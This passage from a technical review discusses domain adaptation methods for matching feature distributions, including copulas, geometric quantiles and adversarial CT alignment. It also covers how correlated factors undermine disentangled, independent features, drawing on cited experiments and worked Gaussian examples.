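They tested this on six regression tasks, with 1,000 training points from each domain. The last two columns of the table give the prediction error, which is 1 for a model that always predicts the average. The adapted model in the last column used no target labels. The counts come from a version that also used labels for 5% of the target points.

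| Data set | Variables | Marginals changed | Pairwise copulas changed | Gaussian process, source only | Adapted copula model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 12 | 10 | 5 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Sarcos | 21 | 1 | 8 | 1.80 | 0.62 |
| Rocks-Mines | 60 | 38 | 49 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Hill-Valleys | 100 | 100 | 34 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Axis-Slice | 386 | 226 | 155 | 1.52 | 0.37 |
| Isolet | 617 | 89 | 474 | 1.59 | 0.42 |

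In these data, the dependence between features often changed between domains, sometimes more than the marginals did. On Sarcos, only one marginal had changed and needed per-feature alignment, but eight of about 20 pairwise copulas had changed. These counts depend on the test's sensitivity, and the data consist of measured variables rather than a neural network's features.

According to *From Dependence to Causation* (2016), the method assumes that only a few marginals or dependencies change. On Isolet, about three quarters of the pairwise copulas changed, but the method still had the lowest error of those compared. Without target labels, it can update only the parts that do not involve the outcome, so it cannot correct a change in how the outcome depends on the features.

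Choosing the pairs takes time proportional to D² n log n for n samples, and training on Isolet took about three minutes on a laptop. The copula estimates are sums over individual data points, so the hospital would have to share the ranks of its source features.

### Geometric quantiles

Danda, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Matching High-Dimensional Geometric Quantiles for Test-Time Adaptation of Transformers and Convolutional Networks*, match the whole joint feature distribution with a multidimensional version of ranks. For a distribution F, the index of a point z is the average of the unit vectors that point to z from the data:

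U_F(z) = E[ (z − X) / ‖z − X‖ ], with X drawn from F

In one dimension, each term is +1 or −1 and the index is twice the rank of z, minus 1. In several dimensions, the index also reflects how the features vary together. In the example with two binary features, the point (1, 1) has index (0.35, 0.35) in the source domain and (0.5, 0.5) in the target domain, although the marginals are the same. The indices of all points together determine the distribution.

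The method leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a second network, the adapter, to clean up each target image before classification. The loss is the average squared difference between the source and target indices at reference points chosen from source features that the model classifies confidently.

Danda and colleagues give an example in which perfectly matching the source and target distributions can reverse every label. Two classes form interlocking crescents, and the target data are a rotated copy of the source. Two rotations of the target make the distributions match. One returns the points to their original positions, and the other turns them a further 180 degrees, which swaps the classes.

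Their theorem rules this out under three conditions. Some setting of the adapter must restore the clean data at least approximately, any two adapters that produce the same distribution must be the same map, and the source data must spread out in every dimension. Matching the distributions is then equivalent to training on pairs of corrupted and clean images. The theorem relies on a uniqueness result, which they prove only for finite discrete distributions, and they sketch the rest.

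The second condition rules out the reversed crescents by assumption. A weaker version has to hold only near the adapter's starting point. Danda and colleagues start from an adapter that leaves images unchanged, and argue that this is close enough to the correct solution because the classifier already does better than chance on corrupted images. With the crescents, this would probably work for a small rotation, but beyond 90 degrees the wrong solution is closer to the starting point.

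The table gives average accuracy at the most severe level of corruption. CCT is a compact transformer, and SoTTA is a competing method that relies on batch normalisation.

| Benchmark | ResNet-18, no adaptation | ResNet-18, quantiles | ResNet-18, SoTTA | CCT, no adaptation | CCT, quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 54.4% | 79.4% | 82.2% | 80.3% | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 38.7% | 49.9% | 60.5% | 58.8% | 65.0% |
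| TinyImageNet-C | 20.8% | 25.4% | not reported | 12.8% | 16.0% |

On ResNet-18, Feature Restoration had reached 87.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C with separate histograms and a different source model, a better result than matching the whole distribution gave. The quantile method, however, also works on networks without batch normalisation. It sometimes lowered accuracy, especially on low-contrast images, where a small vision transformer fell from 40.0% to 22.8% on CIFAR-100-C.

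In a typical run, the method uses 10,000 source feature vectors with 512 coordinates each. At four bytes per number, they take up about 20 MB, roughly a thousand times as much as Feature Restoration's histograms for CIFAR-100. The quantile loss needs about 570 MB of memory in total. The implementation keeps a vector for each source image, and a hospital may have to treat these vectors as patient data. Danda and colleagues see no privacy problem because the method itself requires only the distribution of the features.

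### Adapting CT models with redundancy-reduction losses

Miralles, Le Folgoc and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Adaptation of 3D CT Foundation Models for 3D CBCT Segmentation*, use a second network instead of a stored summary to align the joint feature distribution. They adapt liver segmentation models from CT to cone-beam CT, which doctors use during procedures and radiotherapy. Cone-beam CT has a smaller field of view and more artefacts than CT.

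An extractor computes features z, and a later part of the network, f, processes them further. Training adds an adversary f′ that starts as a copy of f:

1. Train f′ to produce outputs like those of f on CT scans and unlike them on cone-beam scans.
2. Train the extractor so that f and f′ produce similar outputs on both.

The first step can succeed only if z contains information about which scanner produced the image, so the second step trains the extractor to remove that information. The method measures similarity by computing the correlation between each output of f and each output of f′. The alignment loss reduces redundancy by pushing the matrix of these correlations towards the identity, much like CIRL's loss.

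Their theorem is that p(z) is the same in both domains when training reaches its optimum, provided that f′ is flexible enough. They call this aligning the "marginal" distributions, where "marginal" means only that the label is left out. The theorem therefore covers dependence between features, but does not establish that the features are independent. It also does not cover p(z, y) or guarantee that training reaches the optimum.

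On the radiotherapy scans, the best run in a search over loss weights reached an F1 score of 90.0%, compared with 66.5% without adaptation and 91.4% for training with target labels. Many other settings scored at least 88.5%, so the result did not depend on one particular choice of weights. But the method trains on labelled CT scans and unlabelled cone-beam scans together, so it would not suit a hospital that cannot share its data.

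### Choosing between direct matching and independence

The table compares what each method matches and what it requires, with D features and n source samples.

| Method | What it matches | Cost | What it needs from the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | Means and covariances | About D²/2 numbers per domain | Labelled features |
| LinearTCA | Means and estimated covariances | About D²/2 numbers | The trained model |
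| Sliced Wasserstein | L projections | L × D multiplications per image, plus sorting | Features, or L stored histograms |
| Copulas | D marginals and D − 1 pairwise copulas | Time proportional to D² n log n | Samples or their ranks |
| Geometric quantiles | The joint feature distribution | n × D stored numbers | Feature vectors |
| Adversarial CT method | The joint feature distribution | A second network during training | Labelled images |

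Direct matching works with an existing source model and preserves real dependence between features, but a better match usually requires more source information. In *Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for EMG-Based Gesture Recognition*, Touko, Ellis and colleagues (2026) decode muscle signals and update only means and variances when they have no source data. With a small store of source examples, they can also match covariances.

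If the features are independent, the hospital has to share only B × D numbers. However, the source model must be trained to produce independent features, and the features must stay independent on the target data.

Matching covariances, like enforcing independence, can fail when the mix of classes changes. Suppose two features each have variance 1 and are uncorrelated within each class, and both are two units higher in tumour tissue. The correlation across all patches is then 0.5 if half of them contain tumour, but 0.26 if a tenth do. CORAL would correct for this difference, even though each kind of tissue looks the same in both cases.

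None of these experiments compares the two remedies on equal terms, because none includes a source model trained for independence. The 16-point advantage of full covariance on EMNIST-DA was measured only on features trained without an independence penalty. A fair test would involve training the same network with and without that penalty, then applying per-feature and joint alignment to each version, using the same target images and no target labels for tuning. The test would also need to include source accuracy, because the penalty could make alignment easier but the classifier worse.

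## When the true factors are themselves correlated

When the true factors are correlated, as body height and foot length are, features cannot be both independent and axis-aligned. If they are independent, at least one must mix factors or lose information. The guarantee for per-feature alignment relies on independence, but only axis-aligned features can each keep the same meaning when the correlation changes.

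### Why an independent prior favours mixtures

Träuble and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a standard VAE can match the distribution of the images perfectly only if its features are entangled, meaning that at least one feature mixes several factors. They assume that the model's prior is fixed and has independent components, that the true factors c are dependent, and that some smooth, invertible map turns the distribution of the factors into the prior.

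The proof compares the true distribution of the factors, p*(c), with the distribution that the model implies for them, p_θ(c). If each image determines its factors, the model's average log likelihood falls short of the best possible value by

KL( p*(x) ‖ p_θ(x) ) = KL( p*(c) ‖ p_θ(c) )

If each feature encodes one factor, an independent prior over the features makes the model's distribution over the factors, p_θ(c), independent too. The true factors are dependent, so the divergence between their distribution and p_θ(c) is positive. A model whose features mix the factors can reduce this divergence to zero.

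The identity used earlier for per-feature alignment shows that the penalty for an axis-aligned model is at least the total correlation of the true factors. For two Gaussian factors with correlation 0.8, the penalty is at least −½ ln(1 − 0.8²) ≈ 0.51 nats per image. It arises because the model assigns tall people with short feet a much higher probability than their actual frequency.

Correlation between the true factors is a stronger objection to disentanglement than the impossibility result of Locatello and colleagues. When the factors are independent, the axis-aligned model is one of infinitely many that fit the images equally well, but when they are correlated and the prior is independent, it fits worse than some models whose latent variables mix the factors. A model that learns a dependent prior would avoid this problem, but the common VAE variants use a fixed independent prior.

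### What models learn from correlated images

Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models to see how much this matters in practice. For 2,880 of them, they used the six unsupervised VAE variants that Locatello and colleagues had tested. In each data set they made one pair of factors correlated and left the others independent.

Entanglement between two factors was measured using decision trees trained to predict each factor from the features. A factor was linked to a feature if the feature's importance for predicting it exceeded a threshold, and the entanglement score was the highest threshold at which the links still connected the two factors. A higher score means the factors share features more heavily.

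| Correlated pair | Strongest correlation | Weakest correlation | No correlation | Other pairs, at the strongest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes: object size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 2D Shapes: orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D: two movements of a robot arm | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The effect is large on 3D Shapes but much smaller on the other two datasets, where models separate even uncorrelated factors less well. In the 3D Shapes model with the best DCI score, one feature varied along the main line of the correlation and another across it, much like the sum and difference of the two correlated factors. The usual disentanglement scores showed no clear trend with correlation strength, partly because they average over all the factors, so a developer who checked only the overall score could miss the problem.

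The entangled features still contained the information needed to separate the factors. The same model could reconstruct combinations of size and angle that had essentially zero probability in training, and its codes for them extended the pattern of the training codes as expected.

This helps to explain why a few labels can repair the features. Träuble and colleagues fitted a linear regression from the two entangled features to the two true factors, and replaced the features with its predictions. The average score on 3D Shapes fell from 0.38 to 0.17 with 100 labelled images, and only to 0.15 with 10,000. This failed in some cases where the correlation was spread over more than two features, or where a factor such as colour had no natural order.

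Träuble and colleagues got better results by training Ada-GVAE, the method for learning from pairs described earlier, on pairs of images that differed in a single factor. The models often reached a perfect DCI score, however strong the correlation. But a hospital cannot easily obtain two tissue images that differ only in nuclear size.

### Alignment can undo a real change

Suppose c₁ is nuclear size and c₂ is cell density, both Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Their correlation is 0.8 at the source hospital and 0 at the target hospital, and nothing else differs. The label depends only on whether c₁ is positive.

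A model trained for independence could learn the standardised sum and difference:

z₁ = (c₁ + c₂) / √3.6 and z₂ = (c₁ − c₂) / √0.4

These features are independent in the source domain, and together they contain all the information about both factors. The classifier can recover c₁ exactly as 0.949 z₁ + 0.316 z₂.

At the target, z₁ has variance 0.56 and z₂ has variance 5. Per-feature alignment treats this as a fault and rescales both to variance 1. The classifier's estimate of c₁ then becomes

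0.894 c₁ + 0.447 c₂

Its correlation with c₁ is 0.894, so its sign is right with probability 1 − arccos(0.894)/π, or 85%. Before adaptation it was always right.

If the features had been c₁ and c₂, per-feature alignment would not have changed them, because each has the same distribution in both domains. The table also shows what happens if the hospital matches the covariances of these features using the symmetric square roots from CORAL.

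| Features | Adaptation | Remaining KL(q ‖ p), in nats | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum and difference | None | 1.27 | 100% |
| Sum and difference | One feature at a time | 0 | 85% |
| c₁ and c₂ | One feature at a time | 1.27 | 100% |
| c₁ and c₂ | Covariances | 0 | 85% |

In this example, the better match gives the worse classifier. The sum and difference are independent in both domains, so aligning each feature separately achieves everything Eastwood and colleagues hoped for from independent features, including a perfect match of p(z). Matching covariances produces the same error. Both methods assume that the target features should have the source's joint distribution, but the tissue itself differs between the domains.

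Axis-aligned features are safe in this example only because each factor's distribution stays the same. If the second hospital's patients also had larger nuclei on average, per-feature alignment would remove that difference too.

### What independence costs each feature

The classifier in this example could recover c₁ because it was free to combine both features. If each factor has to be read from its own feature, making the features independent does harm even in the source domain.

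Łazęcka and Szczurek (2026), in *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning*, analyse this trade-off for linear transformations of a representation. They pair each feature with one known factor and maximise the sum of the correlations within the pairs, under different restrictions on the features. They prove that requiring uncorrelated features cannot increase the maximum and usually lowers it. Requiring each feature to correlate only with its own factor lowers it at least as much.

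Unrestricted features can each have a correlation of 1 with their factor, c₁ or c₂, while uncorrelated features can reach only 0.894. A feature that correlates with c₁ but not with c₂ must be proportional to c₁ − 0.8c₂, and its correlation with c₁ is only 0.6. Łazęcka and Szczurek also give a family of solutions between the uncorrelated and unrestricted ones, so a developer can choose how much alignment with the factors to give up.

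In *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021) measured the loss in a similar Gaussian example with noisy observations. The correlation was 0.8 in training and 0 in testing. The figures show how much of the factors' variance each model explained.

| Requirement on the two features | Training | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Independent | 69.8% | 65.0% |
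| Independent once either factor is known | 90.9% | 90.9% |

The unrestricted model used the correlation to compensate for noise, and this stopped working when the correlation disappeared. Independent features did worse in both settings. For discrete factors, Funke and colleagues prove that if two factors are dependent but their features are independent, at least one feature must lose information about its factor.

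An alternative is conditional independence. Once we know a patch's nuclear size, the feature for size should give no further information about the feature for density. The features can still be correlated, because the factors are. In an experiment on face photographs where most men in the training set were smiling, an ordinary classifier failed to recognise 49% of non-smiling men. Conditional independence reduced this to 25%.

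Enforcing conditional independence requires labels for the factors during training, and the shuffling method that Funke and colleagues use works only for discrete factors. Conditional independence also leaves the features dependent, so it does not provide the guarantee that Eastwood and colleagues wanted.

### Requiring only that every combination is possible

Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, replace independence with a weaker condition that needs no labels. The support of a distribution is the set of values that can occur. Factorised support means that

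support of p(z) = support of p(z₁) × … × support of p(z_D)

Features have factorised support when any value of one can occur with any value of the others, however rarely. For example, cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, but a cow on sand is still possible. Independent features always have factorised support, but strongly correlated features can have it too.

Wang and Jordan, in *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021), had reached the same criterion from a causal definition of disentanglement. The criterion is not met when two factors are perfectly correlated, as in the first invented hospital. Wang and Jordan acknowledge that, in such a case, their method for learning features that cause the label captures neither the genuine feature nor the spurious one.

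Suppose two factors each range from 0 to 1 and every combination occurs, so their support is a square. Replacing the factors with their sum and difference turns the square into a diamond. Some combinations of the new features' values then never occur, which is how the criterion can expose the mixture. A linear transformation keeps the support a rectangle with sides along the axes only if it does no more than reorder, rescale or shift the factors.

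However, the criterion cannot distinguish the true factors from mixtures of them in two cases. Gaussian factors can take any value, so the support of c₁ and c₂ is the whole plane, and so is the support of their sum and difference. Even when the factors are bounded and their support is a square, a nonlinear map can take the square onto itself while mixing both coordinates. Roth and colleagues rely on the network's architecture to favour the right solution, as earlier unsupervised methods do.

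Their training loss, HFS, works with pairs of features:

1. Encode a batch of images.
2. For a pair of features, combine every value of one in the batch with every value of the other.
3. Measure the distance from each combination to the nearest code that really occurs in the batch, and keep the largest of these distances.
4. Add up the results for several pairs and add the sum to the reconstruction error.

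Without the reconstruction error, an encoder could reduce all the distances to zero by giving every image the same code. The table gives the median DCI disentanglement score on 3D Shapes, where 100 is perfect. Roth and colleagues trained on correlated images and tested on uncorrelated ones.

| Method | No correlation | One correlated pair | Three correlated pairs | One factor correlated with all others |
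|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 70.7 | 71.6 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| HFS | 78.3 | 77.8 | 47.5 | 46.2 |
| β-VAE with HFS | 91.2 | 80.9 | 47.9 | 63.5 |

HFS raised scores in every column, but they remained low when many factors were correlated. Scores were even lower on the other data sets. With one correlated pair, adding HFS raised the β-VAE's score from 9.5 to 19.7 on 2D Shapes and from 20.5 to 28.4 on MPI3D. On MPI3D, the best setting had no independence penalty.

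One likely reason for the remaining failures is that a batch contains few rare combinations. The loss treats these combinations as impossible, so it still pushes strongly correlated features towards independence. It is also sensitive to outliers because it uses only the largest distance. In a separate comparison, however, averaging the distances reduced the score from 76.9 to 61.1 when the factors were uncorrelated.

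Experiments that change a factor can provide more information. In *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) study data in which an intervention sets a factor to a fixed value, so that the factor's possible values no longer depend on the values of its causes. They prove that perfect interventions identify the factors up to their order and scale, with no assumption about how the factors depend on one another. Pathologists can change the stain in this way, but they cannot set the size of the nuclei in a patient's tissue.

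*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) describes another approach, a training objective that mixes parts of the codes of different images and requires the results to be valid. On 3D Shapes, the method's DCI score was 0.84 when the factors were uncorrelated and about 0.80 when one, two or three pairs of factors were strongly correlated. The experiment used only three random seeds. Its setup also differs from that of Roth and colleagues, so the scores are not directly comparable.

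### Defining factors by how they act on the data

Factorised support still depends on which combinations of factors occur. *Mechanistic Independence*, by Matthes, Han and Shen, instead defines factors by how each one changes the pixels of an image. This definition depends only on the generator f, which turns factors into an image, and not on the factors' distribution.

Their strictest condition, Type D, says that no pixel responds to two different factors:

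(∂f / ∂z_i) ⊙ (∂f / ∂z_j) = 0 for i ≠ j

where ⊙ multiplies the two effects pixel by pixel. Functional orthogonality, described earlier, requires only that these products add up to zero. Suppose an image has two pixels, one showing c₁ and the other c₂. The sum and difference each change both pixels, so they violate Type D, while c₁ and c₂ satisfy it. Changing the correlation from 0.8 to 0 makes no difference, because it changes how often each image occurs and not what the factors do to it.

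Most images break this condition, so Matthes and colleagues also give weaker ones:

| Type | Condition | Where it fails in images |
|---|---|---|
| D | No pixel responds to two factors | Shadows, reflections, transparency and partial occlusion |
| M | No factor's set of pixels contains another's | An object visible only through its reflection |
| S | The factors' effects involve the fewest pixels when the true factors are the coordinates | Possible only if more than half the affected pixels are shared, when each factor is a single number |
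| H₂ | The image is a sum of parts that each depend on one factor | Most shadows, reflections and partial occlusion |

For each type, they prove that if the true generator and the learned one both satisfy the condition, the model recovers the true factors up to their order and a separate transformation of each. A factor may be a block of several numbers, such as an object's position and colour. The block must not split into parts that satisfy the same condition, because a model could otherwise recombine those parts differently. Types M and H₂ need additional assumptions about the generator.

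The theorems also require smooth generators and a set of factor values in which every factor can vary at least slightly at each point, but not every combination has to be possible. For example, the theory would still apply if body height and foot length were confined to a diagonal band, so that no very tall people had very short feet. The factorised support assumption would fail in that case. Neither approach can handle perfectly correlated factors.

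For tissue slides, the theory suits separate objects better than properties of the same object. The pixels that change with a nucleus's size are among those that change with its stain strength, so Types D and M both fail. The model might separate two nuclei that do not overlap, but it could leave each nucleus's size and stain strength mixed within that nucleus's block.

Testing has so far been limited. Enforcing type S directly takes too much computation, so Matthes and colleagues used a simpler loss that adds a penalty when a pixel depends on several blocks. On artificial data with two, three or five blocks, training with this loss usually recovered the blocks when they shared few outputs, but more often ended in a poor solution when they overlapped more. The researchers drew the factors independently from a standard Gaussian, so the experiment did not test the theory's main attraction,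 which is that it allows correlated factors.

Matthes and colleagues also point out that, without assumptions about the distribution, the functional orthogonality that Simon and colleagues use can leave some mixing, even for generators that preserve all distances locally.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Synergy Between Sufficient Changes and Sparse Mixing Procedure for Disentangled Representation Learning*, combine both kinds of assumption. Their factors must be independent within each domain but may be correlated in the pooled data. They also assume that some factors have no effect on certain parts of the observation, which reduces the number of domains required. If the observations allow the model to isolate each factor in turn, three domains can be enough for four factors, whereas iMSDA's theorem requires nine. The method would still not cover nuclear size and cell density if they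 are dependent within a hospital. The model of Ng and colleagues, described earlier, allows such dependence but needs far more domains.

### When independence does no harm

The argument against independent features is strongest when correlations change. Feature Restoration assumes measurement shift, in which the tissue itself does not change. The source's joint feature distribution is therefore the right target, and aligning to it cannot erase a real change in the tissue.

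In the Gaussian example, suppose the correlation stays at 0.8 and the new scanner doubles the recorded values of both factors. The sum and difference then double too. Per-feature alignment halves them, which restores the features the classifier was trained on, even though each feature mixes two factors.

It does matter if the scanner doubles only c₂. The mixtures then become correlated, as in the earlier example of stain contrast, while features that encode c₁ and c₂ need only one correction. More generally, increasing transformations of single factors leave the copula unchanged, so correcting each axis-aligned feature with an increasing function restores the whole joint distribution. Per-feature alignment therefore does not need independence in this case, provided the adaptation changes each feature separately. Feature Restoration lacks this protection because it retrains the whole extractor.

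Stable correlations can also improve predictions. In Funke and colleagues' experiment, the unrestricted model did one point better than the conditionally independent one as long as the correlation held, because each noisy measurement helped correct the other. If large nuclei and crowded cells go together at every hospital, using both can make a classifier more accurate.

Hu and Chen (2026), in *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations*, compare methods on seven data sets. For the three image sets, they reversed the training correlations at test time. For the other four, which contain sensor recordings, they tested on new people or new operating conditions without deliberately changing the correlations. All methods had labels for the factors, and the table gives their accuracy.

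| Data set | Plain training | Independence | Conditional independence | Factorised support (HFS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, reversed | 79.2% | 56.9% | 58.5% | 66.5% |
| Coloured clothing, reversed | 77.8% | 62.1% | 61.8% | 66.2% |
| Dogs and backgrounds, reversed | 55.6% | 52.3% | 53.0% | 46.8% |
| UCI-HAR, human activity | 71.2% | 74.9% | 71.4% | 67.1% |
| RealWorld, human activity | 64.6% | 66.0% | 65.4% | 48.9% |
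| HHAR, human activity | 80.8% | 80.9% | 80.2% | 78.2% |
| MFD, machine faults | 72.7% | 76.3% | 78.8% | 75.4% |

Penalising dependence reduced accuracy by 22 points on the coloured digits, but matched or beat plain training on all four sensor data sets. This fits the view that enforcing independence does the most harm when correlations change sharply. However, the coloured digits and the sensor data are also different kinds of data, and some of the gains are smaller than the variation between runs.

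The alternatives did not do better overall. HFS fell below plain training on six of the seven data sets, despite its higher disentanglement scores in Roth and colleagues' experiments. Conditional independence did poorly on the image sets because Hu and Chen had also built in correlations within each label. On the coloured digits, for example, the label was "odd" or "even", and the digits within each group had different typical colours. Making the features independent given the label therefore removed information about which digit the image showed. Hu and Chen's own method looks for such subgroups and enforces independence within each one. It reached 85.2% on the digits and beat every competing method on all seven data sets.

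A hospital with only unlabelled target slides may be unable to tell whether a changed correlation comes from its patients or its scanner. The paired scans suggested earlier would also help here, because any difference between them must come from the recording.

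## Whether disentangled features transfer across domains

To test the remedy that Eastwood and colleagues proposed, we would train one network to learn independent features and another in the ordinary way, align the marginals of both, and compare their accuracy in the target domain. We found no such experiment in a limited search, which did not cover every paper that cites Feature Restoration. Most of the available evidence is instead about whether disentangled features still work in a new domain without adaptation, and it mostly concerns axis alignment rather than independence.

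### The missing experiment

Mason and Eastwood, who both worked on Feature Restoration, also covered it in their theses. Mason (2021), in *Few-shot Learning in Changing Domains*, repeats the caveat about independence, states that the features are not independent, and leaves disentanglement as a possible improvement. Eastwood, in *Shift happens*, treats Feature Restoration and disentanglement as separate works. The abstract presents the first as preparation for a new measurement device and the second as preparation for a change in the task, and does not mention combining them.

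Mason's thesis gives a better idea of how much dependence matters on EMNIST-DA, a set of shifted characters. The table shows average accuracy for different numbers of unlabelled target images per class.

| What the method matches | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian per feature | 49.3% | 49.9% | 50.4% | 50.7% | 50.6% |
| One joint Gaussian | 55.4% | 59.7% | 61.0% | 63.3% | 68.3% |
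| Histograms (Feature Restoration) | 50.8% | 50.5% | 60.1% | 63.1% | 75.6% |

The method that stores only a mean and variance for each feature barely improves with more images, so its main problem is the information it leaves out rather than poor estimates of those statistics.

The thesis also reports how closely the two Gaussian methods restored each character's original features. Matching separate Gaussians reduced the average distance to the original features only from 3.2 to 2.9, while matching a joint Gaussian reduced it to 2.0. Matching covariances therefore seems to help restore individual features as well as accuracy. But matching histograms reduced the distance to 1.8 without using covariances, so these results do not show that independent features would have improved Feature Restoration.

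None of the closest available results fully tests whether disentangled features transfer across domains. Significant-Subspace Alignment aligns coordinates that are uncorrelated but not necessarily independent. StableNet and CIRL reduce dependence but do not align domains afterwards. Most of iMSDA's gain came from its entropy loss.

### Changes the encoder has already seen

*On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (Dittadi, Träuble et al., 2020) is one of the largest studies of disentanglement and transfer. Its simulated images show a robot finger with three joints next to a cube on a bowl-shaped stage. Seven factors determine each image: the three joint angles, the cube's position along two axes, its rotation and its colour. The factors are partly dependent, because the finger cannot pass through the cube or the floor. The data set has a million simulated images,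 which cover less than 0.1% of the possible factor combinations, and 1,809 labelled photographs of the real robot.

The study trained 1,080 β-VAEs, using ten random seeds for each of 108 combinations of settings. Half of the models learned from single images and half from pairs that differed in one factor, using a version of Ada-GVAE. Of the models trained on pairs, 29% had a DCI disentanglement score above 0.99. Those trained on single images learned entangled features, as the impossibility results suggest.

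To measure transfer, they kept each encoder fixed and trained a separate predictor for each factor, using the encoder's features as input. They tried gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, and neural networks with two hidden layers. The encoders were trained on images with eight cube colours. In some tests the shift was new only to the predictor, and in others it was also new to the encoder.

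| Predictor's training images | Test images | New to the encoder? | Link between disentanglement and lower error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cubes | Seven other colours | No | Strong for trees, mild for networks |
| Four neighbouring colours | Four colours outside that range | No | Strong for trees, mild for networks |
| Four alternating colours | The four colours in between | No | Strong for trees, mild for networks |
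| All eight colours | Four further colours | Yes | Weaker, but still present for trees |
| All eight colours, simulated | Photographs of the real robot | Yes | Minor at best |

The error is the average absolute difference between the true and predicted factors, each scaled from 0 to 1. It excludes colour, so it shows whether a new colour disturbs the prediction of the other factors.

Decision trees depend more than neural networks on the encoder to separate features, because a tree splits the data on one feature at a time. Suppose a feature equals the cube's position plus half its colour, with red as 0 and blue as 1. A tree trained on red cubes would predict a position of 0.8 for a blue cube at 0.3. If position and colour have separate features, the tree can split on position alone. A neural network can combine features to remove the effect of colour. In these experiments, networks seemed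 to transfer better only when disentanglement was very high.

This evidence is correlational, because the researchers could not set the level of disentanglement directly. Training on pairs raised disentanglement, but it may have improved the features in other ways. Among the models trained on pairs, the more disentangled ones also reconstructed images better, so general encoder quality could explain some of the correlation. The contrast between trees and networks is some evidence that axis alignment itself helps, since a generally better encoder should help both.

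All 1,080 models were β-VAEs, so the study also does not show whether disentangled features transfer better than those of an ordinary classifier.

### Why a new scanner is a harder case

The last two rows of the table matter most for domain adaptation, because a new scanner changes the encoder's input images. An encoder that separates the factors perfectly on its training images can still mix them on images from another device.

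For example, suppose a scanner records two numbers for each nucleus. The first is its size plus its stain strength, and the second is its stain strength alone. An encoder could compute

z₁ = first − second = size

z₂ = second = stain strength

If size and stain strength are independent standard Gaussians, these features are independent and axis-aligned. They stay axis-aligned if the second hospital simply uses more stain, because both recorded numbers rise by the same amount and z₁ does not change.

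Now suppose the second hospital's scanner doubles the second number. The same encoder gives

z₁ = size − stain strength

z₂ = 2 × stain strength

The features now have a correlation of −0.71 and a total correlation of 0.35 nats. If the label depends on whether size is above average, the accuracy of a classifier that uses the sign of z₁ falls from 100% to 75%. Per-feature alignment rescales both features but leaves accuracy at 75%, because recovering size requires adding half of z₂ to z₁. Feature Restoration retrains the extractor and could in principle find that correction, but rescaling the two features would match the histograms equally well.

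Whether features are disentangled on the source therefore depends on both the encoder and the source images. The results for the robot photographs fit this explanation, but they do not show how the encoders failed.

Dittadi and colleagues found that adding noise to the training images, which they did for half of the models, helped more than disentanglement. Noise clearly reduced the error on real photographs and on colours the encoder had not seen, but made no difference on colours it had seen. Because the researchers chose which models received noise, this is causal evidence, unlike the link with disentanglement. With noise, the predictors located the cube in the photographs with an average error below 5% along each axis.

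Part of the noise was a smooth grey pattern that the researchers designed by eye to imitate the uneven lighting in the real photographs, so they used some knowledge of the target domain. A vendor who had never seen a hospital's slides would have to guess which kind of noise to add.

None of these tests adapted the encoder to the new images. They show that disentanglement gave the encoder little protection against a large change in appearance, but disentangled features could still be easier to align afterwards.

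### From simulation to real tasks

In 2017, before Feature Restoration, Higgins and colleagues tested whether disentangled features transfer to new domains. Their reinforcement-learning agent, DARLA, learns disentangled features from images, learns to act using those features, and is then tested in a changed environment without further training. It transferred better than conventional agents and better than a version with entangled features. The comparison with the entangled version is closer to causal evidence than a correlation across models. However, changing how strongly a β-VAE is pushed towards disentanglement also changes how much its features retain about the image, so the two versions may have differed in more than disentanglement.

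Dapueto and colleagues (2024) transferred disentangled representations from synthetic to real images and found that some of the disentanglement survived and was useful. This is encouraging for a developer who wants to learn factors from simulated slides, where the factors' true values are known, but partial disentanglement does not provide the guarantee that per-feature alignment needs.

More recent evidence comes from robots that learn from video. A latent action model compares two video frames and summarises the change between them in a short code. In *GDLAM*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) divide this code into four groups and train the groups to capture different causes of change, such as the movement of the robot's gripper. Features within a group may still depend on one another.

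They trained all the models they compared on the same data. When they used the codes to prepare robot policies, they changed only the latent action model. On SIMPLER, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, their policies succeeded 66.7% of the time, 9.4 percentage points more than policies prepared with MVP-LAM, an earlier model. They also trained a linear predictor to recover the robot's actions from the codes, and tested it on simulated tasks that were not in the training data. The predictor's error rose less with their codes than with those from any of the other models.

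Replacing one component while keeping the rest fixed is good evidence that GDLAM improves the policies. It does not show that disentanglement is the reason, because GDLAM also has a different architecture. Removing individual parts of GDLAM lowered its DCI score from 0.88 to between 0.57 and 0.72, but the main ablation does not report how often the weakened versions succeeded at robot tasks. The disentanglement scores may also favour GDLAM, because they are calculated with its code divided into four groups and each earlier model's code as a single group.

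### New combinations of familiar factors

A target domain can also contain familiar factor values in new combinations. A hospital's training images may include pale healthy tissue and dark tumours, for example, but no pale tumours. It seems reasonable to expect a model that represents diagnosis and staining separately to handle the new combination.

Early experiments gave little support for the idea that disentangled features transfer across domains. Montero and colleagues (2021, 2022) concluded that a model's ability to combine factors in new ways had little to do with how disentangled its features were. Schott and colleagues (2022) compared many kinds of representation and found that all of them struggled to learn how the factors produce the images. In one of their tests, they trained models on a random 70% of all factor combinations. This test is fairly easy because about 70% of the combinations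 that differ from a held-out one in a single factor will be in the training set.

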